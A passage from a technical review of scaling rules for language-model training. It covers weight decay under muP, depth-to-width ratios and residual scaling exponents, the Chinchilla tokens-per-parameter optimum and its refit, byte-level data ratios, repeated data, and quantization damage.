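| Network | η | λ | η × λ | Relative change in weights, compared with width 256 |
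|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 256 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Width 4,096, same λ | 0.000625 | 0.1 | 0.0000625 | 1/4 |
| Width 4,096, λ raised 16-fold | 0.000625 | 1.6 | 0.001 | 1 |

Keeping λ constant follows muP's reasoning throughout the run. Raising λ to hold η × λ constant, called independent weight decay, cancels the effect of muP's smaller learning rate after early training. When Kosson and colleagues trained models with up to a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, the learning rate transferred well with independent weight decay and poorly with a constant λ. Several earlier groups had found the same without explaining it. The AdamW rules of Mlodozeniec and colleagues also multiply λ by m in the hidden and output layers.

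Kosson and colleagues conclude that muP's smaller learning rate acts mainly as a warmup, in which a run starts with small steps and then increases them. They were largely able to replace it with a longer or stronger explicit warmup. Runs without weight decay fell in between. In those runs, the weights keep growing until their size is proportional to the learning rate. The relative change in the weights then no longer depends on the learning rate, which may be why some transfer remains.

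Their version of muP scales only the learning rates and omits the special initialization of the output layer. They also assume that equal relative changes in a layer's output lead to equal best learning rates, which they call a heuristic. But the measurements of A are direct, and for most of the run they contradict the assumption behind the 1/n rule. If these measurements hold generally, η × n is the right quantity to match across widths only at the start of training, while the layers still resemble their random initial state. After that, the quantity to match is η × λ, the fraction of each weight that decays per step.

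## Network depth relative to width

The muP rules specify how to adjust training when a network gets wider. Larger models usually have more layers as well, so depth L may need its own rule or a fixed relation to width n. For plain feedforward networks, where each layer passes its output only to the next, theorists have derived L/n as the relevant ratio. Most modern networks add residual connections, which largely remove this role. L/n then matters mainly as a design choice, and experiments have found different best values for it.

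### Products of random matrices

Before training, each layer of a plain network multiplies its input by a random matrix. A simple case has no nonlinear units and L matrices of size n × n, whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/n. Each matrix multiplies the squared length of a vector by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/n.

The logarithm of the final squared length is a sum of L independent terms, each with a mean of about −1/n and a variance of about 2/n. The sum is therefore roughly Gaussian, with mean −L/n and variance 2L/n. The table gives the resulting spread for an input of length 1.

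| Width n | Depth L | L/n | Squared length of the output in about two-thirds of random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.86 to 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.58 to 1.42 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.58 to 1.42 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.09 to 1.51 |
| 100 | 400 | 4 | 0.001 to 0.31 |

Networks with the same depth-to-width ratio L/n have the same spread of outputs, whatever their size. At L/n = 4, most outputs are close to zero, and the average stays at 1 only because a few draws give very large values.

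*Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) proved that the result holds for many other weight distributions. It also holds for ReLU networks, whose units replace negative numbers with zero, except that the variance is 5L/n instead of 2L/n. The same formula describes the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input. When L/n is large, gradients therefore vanish in most initializations and explode in a few, and either problem makes training difficult.

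The order in which L and n grow matters. If n goes to infinity first, every factor becomes 1 and the fluctuations disappear at any depth. If L goes to infinity first, the typical output shrinks to zero. The distribution has a limit between these extremes only if L and n grow at a fixed ratio. The error of the Gaussian approximation depends on L/n², which goes to zero in that limit. This calculation shows that the governing quantity is L/n rather than L/n², which unit analysis could not determine. L/n is also a control variable, since a designer knows it before training.

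### Depth, width and learning in plain networks

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, extends the analysis of L/n from initialization to training. It starts from an infinitely wide network, whose training can be solved exactly, and adds corrections in powers of 1/n. Each correction is about L/n times the size of the one before.

If L/n is almost zero, the hidden layers keep their random initial representations of the input, and training amounts to fitting a linear model. If L/n is small but not negligible, the hidden layers learn, and the first correction describes the trained network well. If L/n is much greater than 1, networks that differ only in their random initial weights behave so differently that the theory no longer usefully describes them. The book estimates a best value of L/n at the upper end of the useful range and shows that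 residual connections raise it.

Under muP, however, hidden layers keep learning even in very wide networks, so whether they learn does not depend on L/n. L/n still determines how much a plain network's initial outputs and gradients vary between random draws of the weights.

In one solvable case, the relevant group also contains the amount of data. Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, studied plain linear networks with a single output. Instead of training by gradient descent, they considered all weights that fit P training examples exactly and gave each setting a probability by Bayes' rule, starting from random Gaussian weights. When L and P are both large but much smaller than n, the predictions depend on these three counts only through

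L × P/n.

At width 10,000, a network with 20 layers and 500 examples therefore has the same value, 1, as one with 50 layers and 200 examples.

A rough argument explains the formula. A product of L random matrices shrinks all but about n/L directions almost to zero. Dividing the number of examples, P, by n/L gives L × P/n. This quantity affects predictions for inputs that point partly in directions absent from the training data.

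Hanin and Zlokapa also asked which depth makes the training data most probable. When the width is proportional to the number of examples, the best depth is the width times a constant that depends on the data. A moderately wrong constant has little effect on this probability, but a depth that grows more slowly than the width makes the data exponentially less probable. The results are exact but cover only linear networks, which people don't train in practice.

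### How residual connections change the problem

In a residual network, each block adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, instead of replacing it. A transformer layer has two such blocks, an attention block that moves information between tokens and a feedforward block that processes each token separately. If h is the stream and F the function that a block computes, the update is

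new h = h + L^(−a) × F(h).

The ordinary transformer has a = 0. Positive values of a shrink each block's contribution as the network gets deeper.

Two requirements limit a to the range from 1/2 to 1. At initialization, the blocks' contributions point in random directions, so their variances add. *MuCon* (2026) gives the total variance of L contributions, each with variance L^(−2a), as L^(1−2a), which stays bounded as L grows only if a is at least 1/2. During training, the changes in the blocks' outputs can line up and add directly. L aligned changes of size L^(−a) add up to L^(1−a), so if a were above 1, the blocks would have less and less effect as L grew.

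Suppose a residual network has L = 64 blocks, each with an output of size 1, and divides each output by L^a. With a = 1/2, it divides by 8. Random outputs sum to about √64 = 8 before the division, so they add about 1 to the stream, while fully aligned outputs would add 8. With a = 1, the network divides by 64, so random outputs add only about 1/8 and fully aligned ones add 1. Training can therefore change the stream by about 1 with a = 1. With a = 1/2, aligned changes would grow as √L, so Adam's learning rate for the blocks has to fall as 1/√L.

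If each block multiplies the stream by a random matrix, as before, and a = 1/2, each layer adds only about 4/(nL) to the variance of the log squared length, so L layers add about 4/n. This total doesn't depend on L, so a designer no longer has to keep L small relative to n to limit these fluctuations. For n = L = 100, the variance is 0.04, compared with 2 in the plain network.

### The dispute over the exponent

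In a stable deep limit, deep networks should have about the same best learning rate as shallow ones. *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) tested this with a = 1/2. The best learning rate transferred across both width and depth, whereas with muP alone it did not transfer to large depths. Networks of different depths also had very similar loss curves at the same settings, especially early in training.

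Greg Yang and colleagues reached the same exponent in 2023 with a scheme called Depth-muP. They argued that a = 1/2 lets different layers learn more diverse features, but that no value of a gives exact transfer across depth. Dey, Zhang and colleagues disagreed in *Don't be lazy* (2025). They trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers and found that the best learning rate and initialization scale stayed the same across depths only with a = 1. They call their full set of rules CompleteP.

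Their theoretical argument concerns blocks that contain two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, in sequence. To change the stream by about 1/L per block, training must change each matrix by an amount proportional to L^(a−1). The effect of changing one matrix at a time is then proportional to

L^(−a) × L^(a−1) = 1/L,

while the additional effect of changing both together is proportional to

L^(−a) × L^(2a−2) = L^(a−2).

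The ratio of the second effect to the first is L^(a−1). With a = 1/2, this ratio is a tenth as large at 100 layers as at one, so each block responds almost linearly to changes in its own weights. With a = 1, the ratio does not depend on depth. Dey and colleagues reason that the best settings for a shallow network cannot also be the best for a deep one if the deep network's blocks lose their nonlinear response to weight changes.

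Mlodozeniec and colleagues obtained transfer with both exponents, and a = 1/2 gave a slightly lower loss in their largest model. Their transformers had an extra normalization step inside attention, but removing it did not reproduce the failure that Dey and colleagues reported. They also noticed that the published CompleteP code used the wrong ε in AdamW for some weights, which Dey and colleagues have since corrected. It is not clear whether this error caused the disagreement.

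*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) offers another explanation, that the right exponent depends on the number of weight matrices in a block. Its theory assigns the Depth-muP rules to blocks with one weight matrix and CompleteP-style rules to blocks with two or more. In its experiments with a GPT-2-style transformer, whose blocks contain several matrices, the best learning rate shifted with depth under the Depth-muP rules and stayed stable under the CompleteP-style rules. This fits the result of Dey and colleagues but not that of Mlodozeniec and colleagues.

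The optimizer also matters. In *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025), the best learning rate stayed at about 1/4 with every residual scaling tested. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) extended a = 1 to optimizers related to Muon. With these optimizers, the best learning rate moved less with depth than with width even at a = 0, but a = 1 gave a consistently lower loss. Transfer worked in every language-model experiment with a = 1, but it remains unclear when a = 1/2 works as well.

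### The shapes of large language models

Residual scaling permits a stable limit at many shapes, so it doesn't determine which shape is best. Designers have mostly kept the aspect ratio n/L near 100. *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) includes three of the models below.

| Model | Width n | Layers L | n/L | L/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 0.0078 |
| GPT-3 175B | 12,288 | 96 | 128 | 0.0078 |
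| Llama-3 70B | 8,192 | 80 | 102 | 0.0098 |
| PaLM 540B | 18,432 | 118 | 156 | 0.0064 |

The two GPT-3 models have the same ratio of depth to width. The larger one is three times as wide and three times as deep, so it has about 3 × 3² = 27 times as many parameters. *Want to understand hyperparameter selection (and why should theorists care)?* mentions this pair as an example of the common practice of scaling depth in proportion to width, and lists the reason for doing so as an open question.

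In all four models, L/n is below 0.01. A plain ReLU network with the GPT-3 ratio would have a variance of 5 × 0.0078 = 0.039, so its squared length would typically vary by about 20% between random draws. A transformer layer contains several matrices in sequence, which would increase this variation, but these models would still be far from the region where plain networks become chaotic. Random fluctuations therefore do not explain why designers avoid much higher ratios of depth to width.

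### A formula for the best shape

In *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), Liu and Gore propose that width and depth reduce the loss in different ways:

loss = c₁/D^(1/3) + c₂/n + c₃/L + c₀,

where D is the number of training tokens and the c's are constants. The width term comes from packing more features into the residual stream than it has dimensions, so that they interfere with one another. The depth term assumes that layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out. The constant c₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the rest is the reducible loss.

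The best shape follows from minimizing c₂/n + c₃/L while holding the number of parameters, about 12Ln², constant. Substituting L = N/(12n²) and setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives

n/L = c₂/(2c₃).

The best aspect ratio is therefore the same at every model size, but only because the two exponents are equal. If the width term fell as n^(−p) and the depth term as L^(−q), with p ≠ q, the best depth would grow as n^(p/q), and the best ratio would change with model size.

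Liu and Gore fitted the constants to the Chinchilla models, a set of language models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, and found a best width-to-depth ratio of about 64. The loss changes little around this value. Doubling the ratio to 128 at the same parameter count makes the model 26% wider and 37% shallower. The width term in the loss falls by 21% and the depth term rises by 59%, but the width term is twice as large at the optimum, so their sum rises by only about 6%. These two terms make up half of the reducible loss in a compute-optimal model, and data accounts for the other half, so the reducible loss rises by about 3%. Liu and Gore estimate that this increase stays below 5% for ratios from about 20 to 180.

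In the same theory, the reducible loss falls only as the one-sixth power of compute, so making up for even a 5% penalty takes about 34% more compute. The fit relies on existing models built by others, most of them close to the proposed optimum. The Farseer models, another set that Liu and Gore examined, all have the same ratio, so their losses cannot be used to separate the effects of width and depth.

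### Experiments that vary the shape

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues compared network shapes and found that a wide range of width-to-depth ratios worked well, with the best near 100. They did not adjust training for depth, which may have disadvantaged their deeper models. Dey and colleagues repeated the comparison with CompleteP, testing 7 to 10 shapes at each of three model sizes and training every model on 20 tokens per parameter.

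| Parameters, excluding embeddings | Best width n | Best depth L | Best n/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 512 | 16 | 32 |
| 300 million | 1,024 | 24 | 43 |
| 1.5 billion | 1,984 | 32 | 62 |

The best width-to-depth ratio rose with model size, which conflicts with a constant optimum, although the comparison covers only three sizes and a coarse set of shapes at each. At 1.5 billion parameters, ratios as low as 11.8 came within 1% of the best loss with CompleteP. With muP alone, the lowest ratio within 1% was 38.7. Part of the apparent disadvantage of depth in earlier work therefore came from poorly adjusted training.

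The same problem affects the evidence of Fahim and Karim, who trained 30 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that the best width grows as the 0.34 power of compute and the best depth as the 0.12 power. Their statement that width should grow 2.8 times faster than depth compares these exponents. A hundredfold increase in compute would make the best model 4.8 times wider and 1.7 times deeper. In their largest comparison, a model with 64 layers and a width-to-depth ratio of 44 had a loss of 2.417, while one with 32 layers and a ratio of 128 had a loss of 2.298.

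They used one peak learning rate for all shapes and a single random seed, with no residual scaling. At width 512 the loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32, an irregular pattern that might have disappeared with more seeds. They attribute the harm from depth to weak gradients in the early layers. That may be right for standard training, but it does not show that a deep model with suitable settings would do worse.

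Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, found the opposite trend in 152 shapes of small models that read text byte by byte. As the parameter count N rose from 0.3 to 50 million, the best depth grew as N^0.46 and the best width as only N^0.27. Their best 50-million-parameter model had 40 layers, compared with 16 for Dey and colleagues. Sun and colleagues did not tune training separately for depth either, but poor tuning of deep models cannot explain why deep models did best. The models had short contexts, very small attention heads and other unusual features, and Sun and colleagues do not claim that the rule applies to large models.

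*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) suggests that the data could also cause such differences. It presents a theoretical analysis of simplified transformers that receive input-output pairs in the prompt and must infer the linear rule connecting them. After training, the layers carry out successive steps of gradient descent on these examples. When the statistics of the inputs change from prompt to prompt, the loss has separate width and depth terms, and the best depth grows with width n as n^ν, so a fixed aspect ratio is best only if ν = 1. Here ν measures how quickly the variance of the inputs falls off from their most variable direction to their least variable one.

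The proposals are easier to compare when each gives the best depth as a power of the width.

| Source | Basis | Best depth grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Gore | formula fitted to existing models | n |
| Dey and colleagues | best shapes at three sizes, with CompleteP | about n^0.5 |
| Fahim and Karim | 30 models, one learning rate | about n^0.35 |
| Sun and colleagues | 152 small byte-level shapes | about n^1.7 |
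| Bordelon and colleagues | theory of in-context regression | n^ν, with ν set by the data |

Architecture can reverse the effect of depth on loss. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ten residual designs with about 400 million parameters at width-to-depth ratios from 76 down to 9.1, tuning the learning rate for each design. With the standard design, the loss rose from 2.759 at 16 layers to 2.782 at 32. With hyper-connections, which keep several residual streams and mix them, it fell from 2.729 to 2.699. It also fell with attention residuals, which let each layer draw on the outputs of all earlier layers. Both newer designs kept improving up to 70 layers.

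At a fixed total parameter count, narrower models have smaller embedding tables, which leaves more parameters for their layers. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with only the layers' total parameter count held constant, and the newer designs still benefited from greater depth. At 1.6 billion parameters, the benefit persisted for attention residuals but was no longer clear for hyper-connections. In the standard design, later layers tend to make weak or redundant changes, whereas layers in the two newer designs remained more distinct. The best aspect ratio for one architecture may therefore be wrong for another, even at the same size and on the same data.

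### Equal loss at different aspect ratios

The controlled experiments agree more on how flat the optimum is than on where it lies. For standard transformers with well-tuned training, changing the aspect ratio by about a factor of two usually changes the loss very little. Even the shape of the loss curve can stay the same at ratios from 32 to 320, as a later section describes. This could mean that the ratio hardly affects what a network learns, or only that its effects on the loss cancel out.

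Average benchmark scores show no sign that the width-to-depth ratio has an effect separate from its effect on loss. Dey and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models that reached similar losses. One had 32 layers, a ratio of 62 and a loss of 2.326 with a = 1/2, and the other had 179 layers, a ratio of 4.6 and a loss of 2.330 with CompleteP. Both averaged 54.3% on tests of common sense, knowledge and reading comprehension. However, an average can hide offsetting differences between tasks, and the two models also followed different training rules.

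The in-context regression theory contains a case in which equal loss conceals a large difference. Suppose the inputs have the same statistics in every training prompt and the prompts are very long. Bordelon and colleagues proved that a network of any depth can then reach zero loss, because it can store those statistics in its weights. By their formula, if the variance of the inputs later changes by a factor s in every direction, the error relative to always predicting zero is

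(1 − s)^(2L).

| Change in input variance, s | Relative error, 1 layer | Relative error, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| 2.5 | 2.25 | 25.6 |

The deeper network does much better after the smaller change and much worse after the larger one, although the two networks are indistinguishable on the training distribution. Real language models are far more complicated, so the size and direction of such effects may be quite different. But a flat loss curve cannot rule them out, so tests of whether the aspect ratio matters need to include data unlike the training set.

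The ratio also affects speed and memory use. Layers run one after another, so a deep, narrow model responds more slowly than a shallow, wide one of the same size. However, the deep model's layers are smaller, which helps on hardware with little memory, where they can be loaded one at a time. Because the loss is nearly constant over a wide range of shapes, designers can reasonably choose the ratio based on speed and memory.

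## Training tokens per parameter

A developer training a network with N parameters must choose how many tokens, D, to train it on, and usually expresses this choice as tokens per parameter, D/N. Unit analysis cannot single out D/N, so the case for holding it fixed comes from experiments on how best to use a given amount of compute.

### Dividing a compute budget between parameters and tokens

Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. For each token, a network needs about 2 FLOPs per parameter to make its prediction and about 4 more to compute the gradient. The whole run therefore costs about

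C = 6ND.

With a fixed budget C, doubling the number of parameters means halving the number of tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, modelled the final loss as

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where E, A, B, a and b are constants that they fitted to many training runs. (The exponent a has nothing to do with the residual scaling exponent of the previous section.) E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too few tokens.

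Suppose a developer increases N by 1% and reduces D by 1%, which leaves the compute unchanged. The parameter term falls by about a × 1% of its value and the data term rises by about b × 1% of its value. At the best allocation these two changes cancel, so

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

Solving for D gives

D = (bB/(aA))^(1/b) × N^(a/b).

The best number of tokens D scales as N^(a/b), so the best ratio D/N scales as N^(a/b − 1). This ratio is constant only if a = b. If a is larger than b, the parameter term shrinks faster with N than the data term does with D, so larger models need more tokens per parameter.

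### The Chinchilla experiments and a refit

Before 2022, developers mostly followed advice from Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended that a developer with ten times as much compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Under this advice, each tenfold increase in compute divides D/N by about three. GPT-3 had 1.7 training tokens per parameter, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, had 1.1.

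Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best allocation in three ways. They first trained models of each size for four different lengths and found which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and fitted a parabola to the losses to find the minimum. In these two analyses the best N grew as C^0.50 and C^0.49, so D/N hardly changed with compute. Their third method fitted the loss formula above. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher and outperformed it on a wide range of tests.

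Part of the disagreement with Kaplan's team came from the learning rate. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, but Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model, whatever the amount of data. Losses measured partway through such a run are too high because the learning rate has not yet come down, so short runs look worse than they would with a schedule matched to their length. The apparent best D/N therefore depends on whether the experimenter adjusts other settings along with D.

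The loss formula gave a different answer from the other two methods. Its exponents, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849, imply a rising ratio and about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, then refitted the formula and obtained a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The table shows the allocation formula's results for both sets of constants.

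| Parameters N | Best D/N, original fit | Best D/N, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 27 | 23 |
| 7 billion | 42 | 21 |
| 70 billion | 66 | 18 |
| 700 billion | 102 | 16 |

With the original exponents, a/b is 1.19, so the best number of tokens per parameter rises by 55% for each tenfold increase in N. With the refit exponents, a/b is 0.95, so it falls by 11%. The refit agrees with the first two methods and with how Chinchilla was trained.

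The original fit was wrong because Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over data points instead of summing them, which made the optimizing software stop too early. The team later confirmed this. They had reported that N grows as C to a power between 0.454 and 0.455, a suspiciously narrow confidence interval. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

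The refit is much less certain. The standard errors of its exponents are about 0.02, roughly the size of the difference between the exponents. The central estimate is that the best D/N falls by 16% over a thousandfold increase in compute, but the range within one standard error runs from a 34% fall to an 8% rise, so the data are compatible with a constant ratio but don't establish one.

### How stable the figure of 20 is

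*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the result depends on how parameters are counted, and found a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter with each of three counts. The published parameter counts of the Chinchilla models differ from those a standard formula gives for their widths and depths, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. The paper repeated the fit with the published counts, with the standard formula, and with a modified formula that reproduces most of the published counts. The best ratio fell by between 0.6 and 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute, a slope too small to distinguish clearly from zero.

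Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio but left its trend flat, whereas adding a constant to every count changed the trend. As the constant went from about −40 million to +40 million, the fitted exponent a rose from 0.199 to 0.481. If b is about 0.37, each tenfold increase in N would cut D/N by almost two-thirds at the lowest a and double it at the highest.

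Real conventions for counting parameters can have a similar effect. The embedding table, which stores a vector for each token in the vocabulary, makes up a larger share of a small model than of a large one. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which counting the table in N raised a from 0.135 to 0.366. Whether D/N is the right combination therefore depends partly on the definition of N.

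The best ratio also depends on the data. Besiroglu and colleagues mention another group's finding that higher-quality data lowers it. For models trained on text descriptions of molecules, *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) reports that the best ratio falls as a power of compute, though only in very small runs of 10^15 to 10^18 FLOPs.

Liu and Gore argue on theoretical grounds that both exponents are exactly 1/3 at the best network shape, whatever the data. The best D/N would then be (B/A)³, which is the same for every compute budget but can differ between data sets. Because of the cube, a data set that raised B by 10% would raise the best ratio by 33%. Their claim about the exponents is a hypothesis. The refitted values of 0.35 and 0.37 are close to 1/3, but the values from other fits are not.

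Some of the other fits come from a different loss formula. The Chinchilla formula adds the parameter and data terms, as though a shortage of parameters and a shortage of data did independent harm. *Skaling* (2026) couples the terms instead:

L = E + [(A/N^a)^q + (B/D^b)^q]^(1/q).

Setting q = 1 recovers the Chinchilla formula, while a large q means that the larger term dominates. On one set of models, the coupled formula had an error of about 0.5% when extrapolated to larger N, compared with 1.5% for the additive one. Both formulas give the same allocation rule. At the best allocation, a × (A/N^a)^q equals b × (B/D^b)^q, so D still grows as N^(a/b).

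*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the coupled formula to transformers with 60 to 271 million parameters and predicted the losses of a 778-million-parameter model to within 0.3%. Its exponents, a = 0.112 and b = 0.126, are about a third as large as Chinchilla's, but a/b is 0.89, again not far from 1. Its constants imply a best ratio of about 22 tokens per parameter at 100 million parameters and 17 at 1 billion, excluding embeddings. These ratios are sensitive to the fit, since a 1% error in A or B changes the best D by about 8%.

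An exact optimum would be hard to find because the loss is so flat around it. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a D/N that is off by a factor of two at fixed compute raises the reducible loss (the part above E) by less than 1%. A factor of four raises it by about 3%, which 18% more compute would offset. The flatness also makes the choice of fitting method matter. If a and b differ, the loss rises more steeply on one side of the minimum than on the other, so fitting a symmetric parabola can misplace the minimum. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examines this weakness in Hoffmann's second method, which became the most widely used of the three.

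### Tokens, bytes and information

The ratio also depends on the tokenizer. If a model with 1 billion parameters trains on 60 gigabytes of English, it gets 20 tokens per parameter with a tokenizer that averages 3 bytes per token and 13 with one that averages 4.57. (A byte is one letter or punctuation mark in plain English text.)

In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best ratio of training data to parameters stays constant when data is counted in tokens or in bytes. They trained 988 models with 50 million to about 7 billion parameters, using the Byte Latent Transformer architecture. It reads individual bytes and groups them into segments, which the main part of the network processes as if they were tokens. By adjusting a threshold, the team could vary the average segment length from 1 to 12 bytes without changing the number of parameters.

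For each segment length and compute budget, they found the amount of text that gave the lowest loss. Let r be the number of bytes per segment. The best amount of text grew as C^0.475 × r^0.479. Since compute is now about 6N × bytes/r, the best number of bytes per parameter changes as

C^(−0.05) × r^(−0.042).

Both exponents are close to zero. Going from 1 to 12 bytes per segment lowers the optimal number of bytes per parameter by only 10%, while the optimal number of segments per parameter falls by a factor of 13. At a budget of 10^20 FLOPs, the optimum was near 60 bytes per parameter at every segment length. The Llama 3 tokenizer averages 4.57 bytes per token on English, so this equals about 13 tokens per parameter. This is lower than Chinchilla's 20, even though Limisiewicz and colleagues exclude embeddings from N, which raises the ratio.

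Although the exponent of C is small, the best number of bytes per parameter falls by 29% over a thousandfold increase in compute (95% interval 21% to 37%). A further 320 models with ordinary tokenizers gave C^0.501 instead of C^0.475, which implies a 1% rise over the same increase, with an interval from a 33% fall to a 56% rise. All these runs used the same learning rate. The best learning rate usually depends on width, so this could have put some model sizes at a disadvantage and biased the exponent.

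Bytes are a better unit than tokens for English, but they are also a convention. The standard encoding uses one byte for a Latin letter and two for a Cyrillic one, so a Russian text takes about twice as many bytes as its English translation. Limisiewicz and colleagues repeated the experiment in several languages. They also made an artificial version of English by inserting a meaningless byte between each pair of real ones.

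| Training text | Bytes needed for the same content, relative to English | Best bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 62 |
| French | 1.2 | 58 |
| Vietnamese | 1.4 | 61 |
| Arabic | 1.6 | 76 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 96 |
| English with dummy bytes | 2.0 | 91 |
| Hindi | 2.6 | 96 |

The padded English is the most informative case because it has the same content as ordinary English. The optimum would have stayed at 62 if only the number of bytes mattered, and doubled to 124 if only the content mattered. The measured value was 91, so neither bytes nor content gives a ratio that carries over exactly. A developer who changes only the tokenizer can still keep bytes per parameter fixed, as Limisiewicz and colleagues recommend.

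### Active parameters and repeated data

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. The active parameters, those that process a given token, are therefore far fewer than the total. DeepSeek-V3 (2024) has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is 22 tokens per total parameter, or 400 per active parameter. Compute depends on the active count, but the inactive parameters still add to what the model can store. The Chinchilla formula has a single parameter count, N, so it does not determine which ratio to match.

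The token count D has a similar ambiguity, because developers short of good text train on some of it several times. Huang and colleagues estimate what these repeats are worth by replacing D with an effective amount of data. If a model makes R passes over U unique tokens, the effective amount is

U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))],

where R* measures how slowly repeats lose their value. In their fit, R* grows as (U/N)^0.45 and equals 14.6 at 100 unique tokens per parameter. Four passes are then worth 3.3 passes over fresh data at 12.5 unique tokens per parameter and 3.8 at 400. The value of a repeated token thus depends on another dimensionless ratio, U/N.

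Repeating a small part of the data many times is more harmful. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters, holding D/N fixed within each comparison. Fresh documents made up 90% of the training tokens, and the other 10% came from a small pool that the model saw many times. They varied the size of the pool, and therefore the number of repeats, while keeping the total number of tokens the same.

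The loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. For the largest model, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times. The model would have reached the same loss with fresh data and 67% of the compute, though this is a rough estimate because it relies on a baseline curve fitted to six runs. Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest that a model loses some general accuracy by fitting a pool of this size, whereas a much smaller pool contains less to fit and a much larger one resembles fresh data. They found the same peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated examples, so it may not be specific to language models.

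The size of the most harmful pool of repeated data grew as N^1.84, so the number of pool tokens per parameter at which the damage peaks rises with model size, from about 0.0015 at 34 million parameters to 0.013 at 344 million. Repetition can damage two models by quite different amounts even if they have the same D/N and the same share of repeated data.

### Why developers train beyond the optimum

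The compute-optimal ratio minimizes the loss for a given training cost, but running the model also costs money, roughly in proportion to N. A smaller model trained on more tokens can therefore be cheaper overall. The table starts from a 70-billion-parameter model at the optimum of the refitted Chinchilla formula and shows what smaller models would need to reach the same loss.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Cost per use |
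|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 93 | 1.26 | 0.5 |
| 17.5 billion | 1,300 | 4.5 | 0.25 |

Reaching the same loss with half the parameters takes little extra training compute, but reaching it with a quarter of them takes much more. By the same formula, a model with less than about 15% of the original parameters could not reach this loss with any amount of data, because its parameter term alone would be too large. The last row is an extrapolation, as few of the original runs had such high ratios of tokens to parameters.

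Developers now train models on far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. Huang and colleagues collected the parameter and token counts of 257 published models. The median number of tokens per parameter was about 6,800 for dense models below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 from 1 to 10 billion, and 210 from 10 to 100 billion. For mixtures of experts, it was 1,640 per active parameter. A small research model trained at 20 tokens per parameter therefore poorly represents most deployed models, even if its other ratios match theirs.

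The difference can reverse a choice between architectures. Huang and colleagues compared ordinary transformers with a variant that feeds each token's final internal state into the processing of the next token, which uses about 20% more compute per token. When the compute budget allowed the ordinary model two passes over its data, the variant needed 8% more compute to reach the same loss at 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, but 15% to 18% less at 100 and 44% to 48% less at 400. These results depended far more on U/N than on model size, so in this respect models with matched ratios did behave alike.

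### Damage from quantization

To save memory, developers often round a finished model's weights to a few bits each, a step called post-training quantization. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured how much this raises the loss. They trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, covering ratios up to almost 1,000, and then rounded the weights to different precisions. The increase in loss followed

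δ = K × D^g/N^h × e^(−P/p),

where P is the number of bits per weight and K, g, h and p are fitted constants. The exponents g and h were similar, so the damage is roughly a power of D/N. It grew with training data at every model size, and three different rounding methods gave the same pattern. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into each weight, which makes rounding more harmful.

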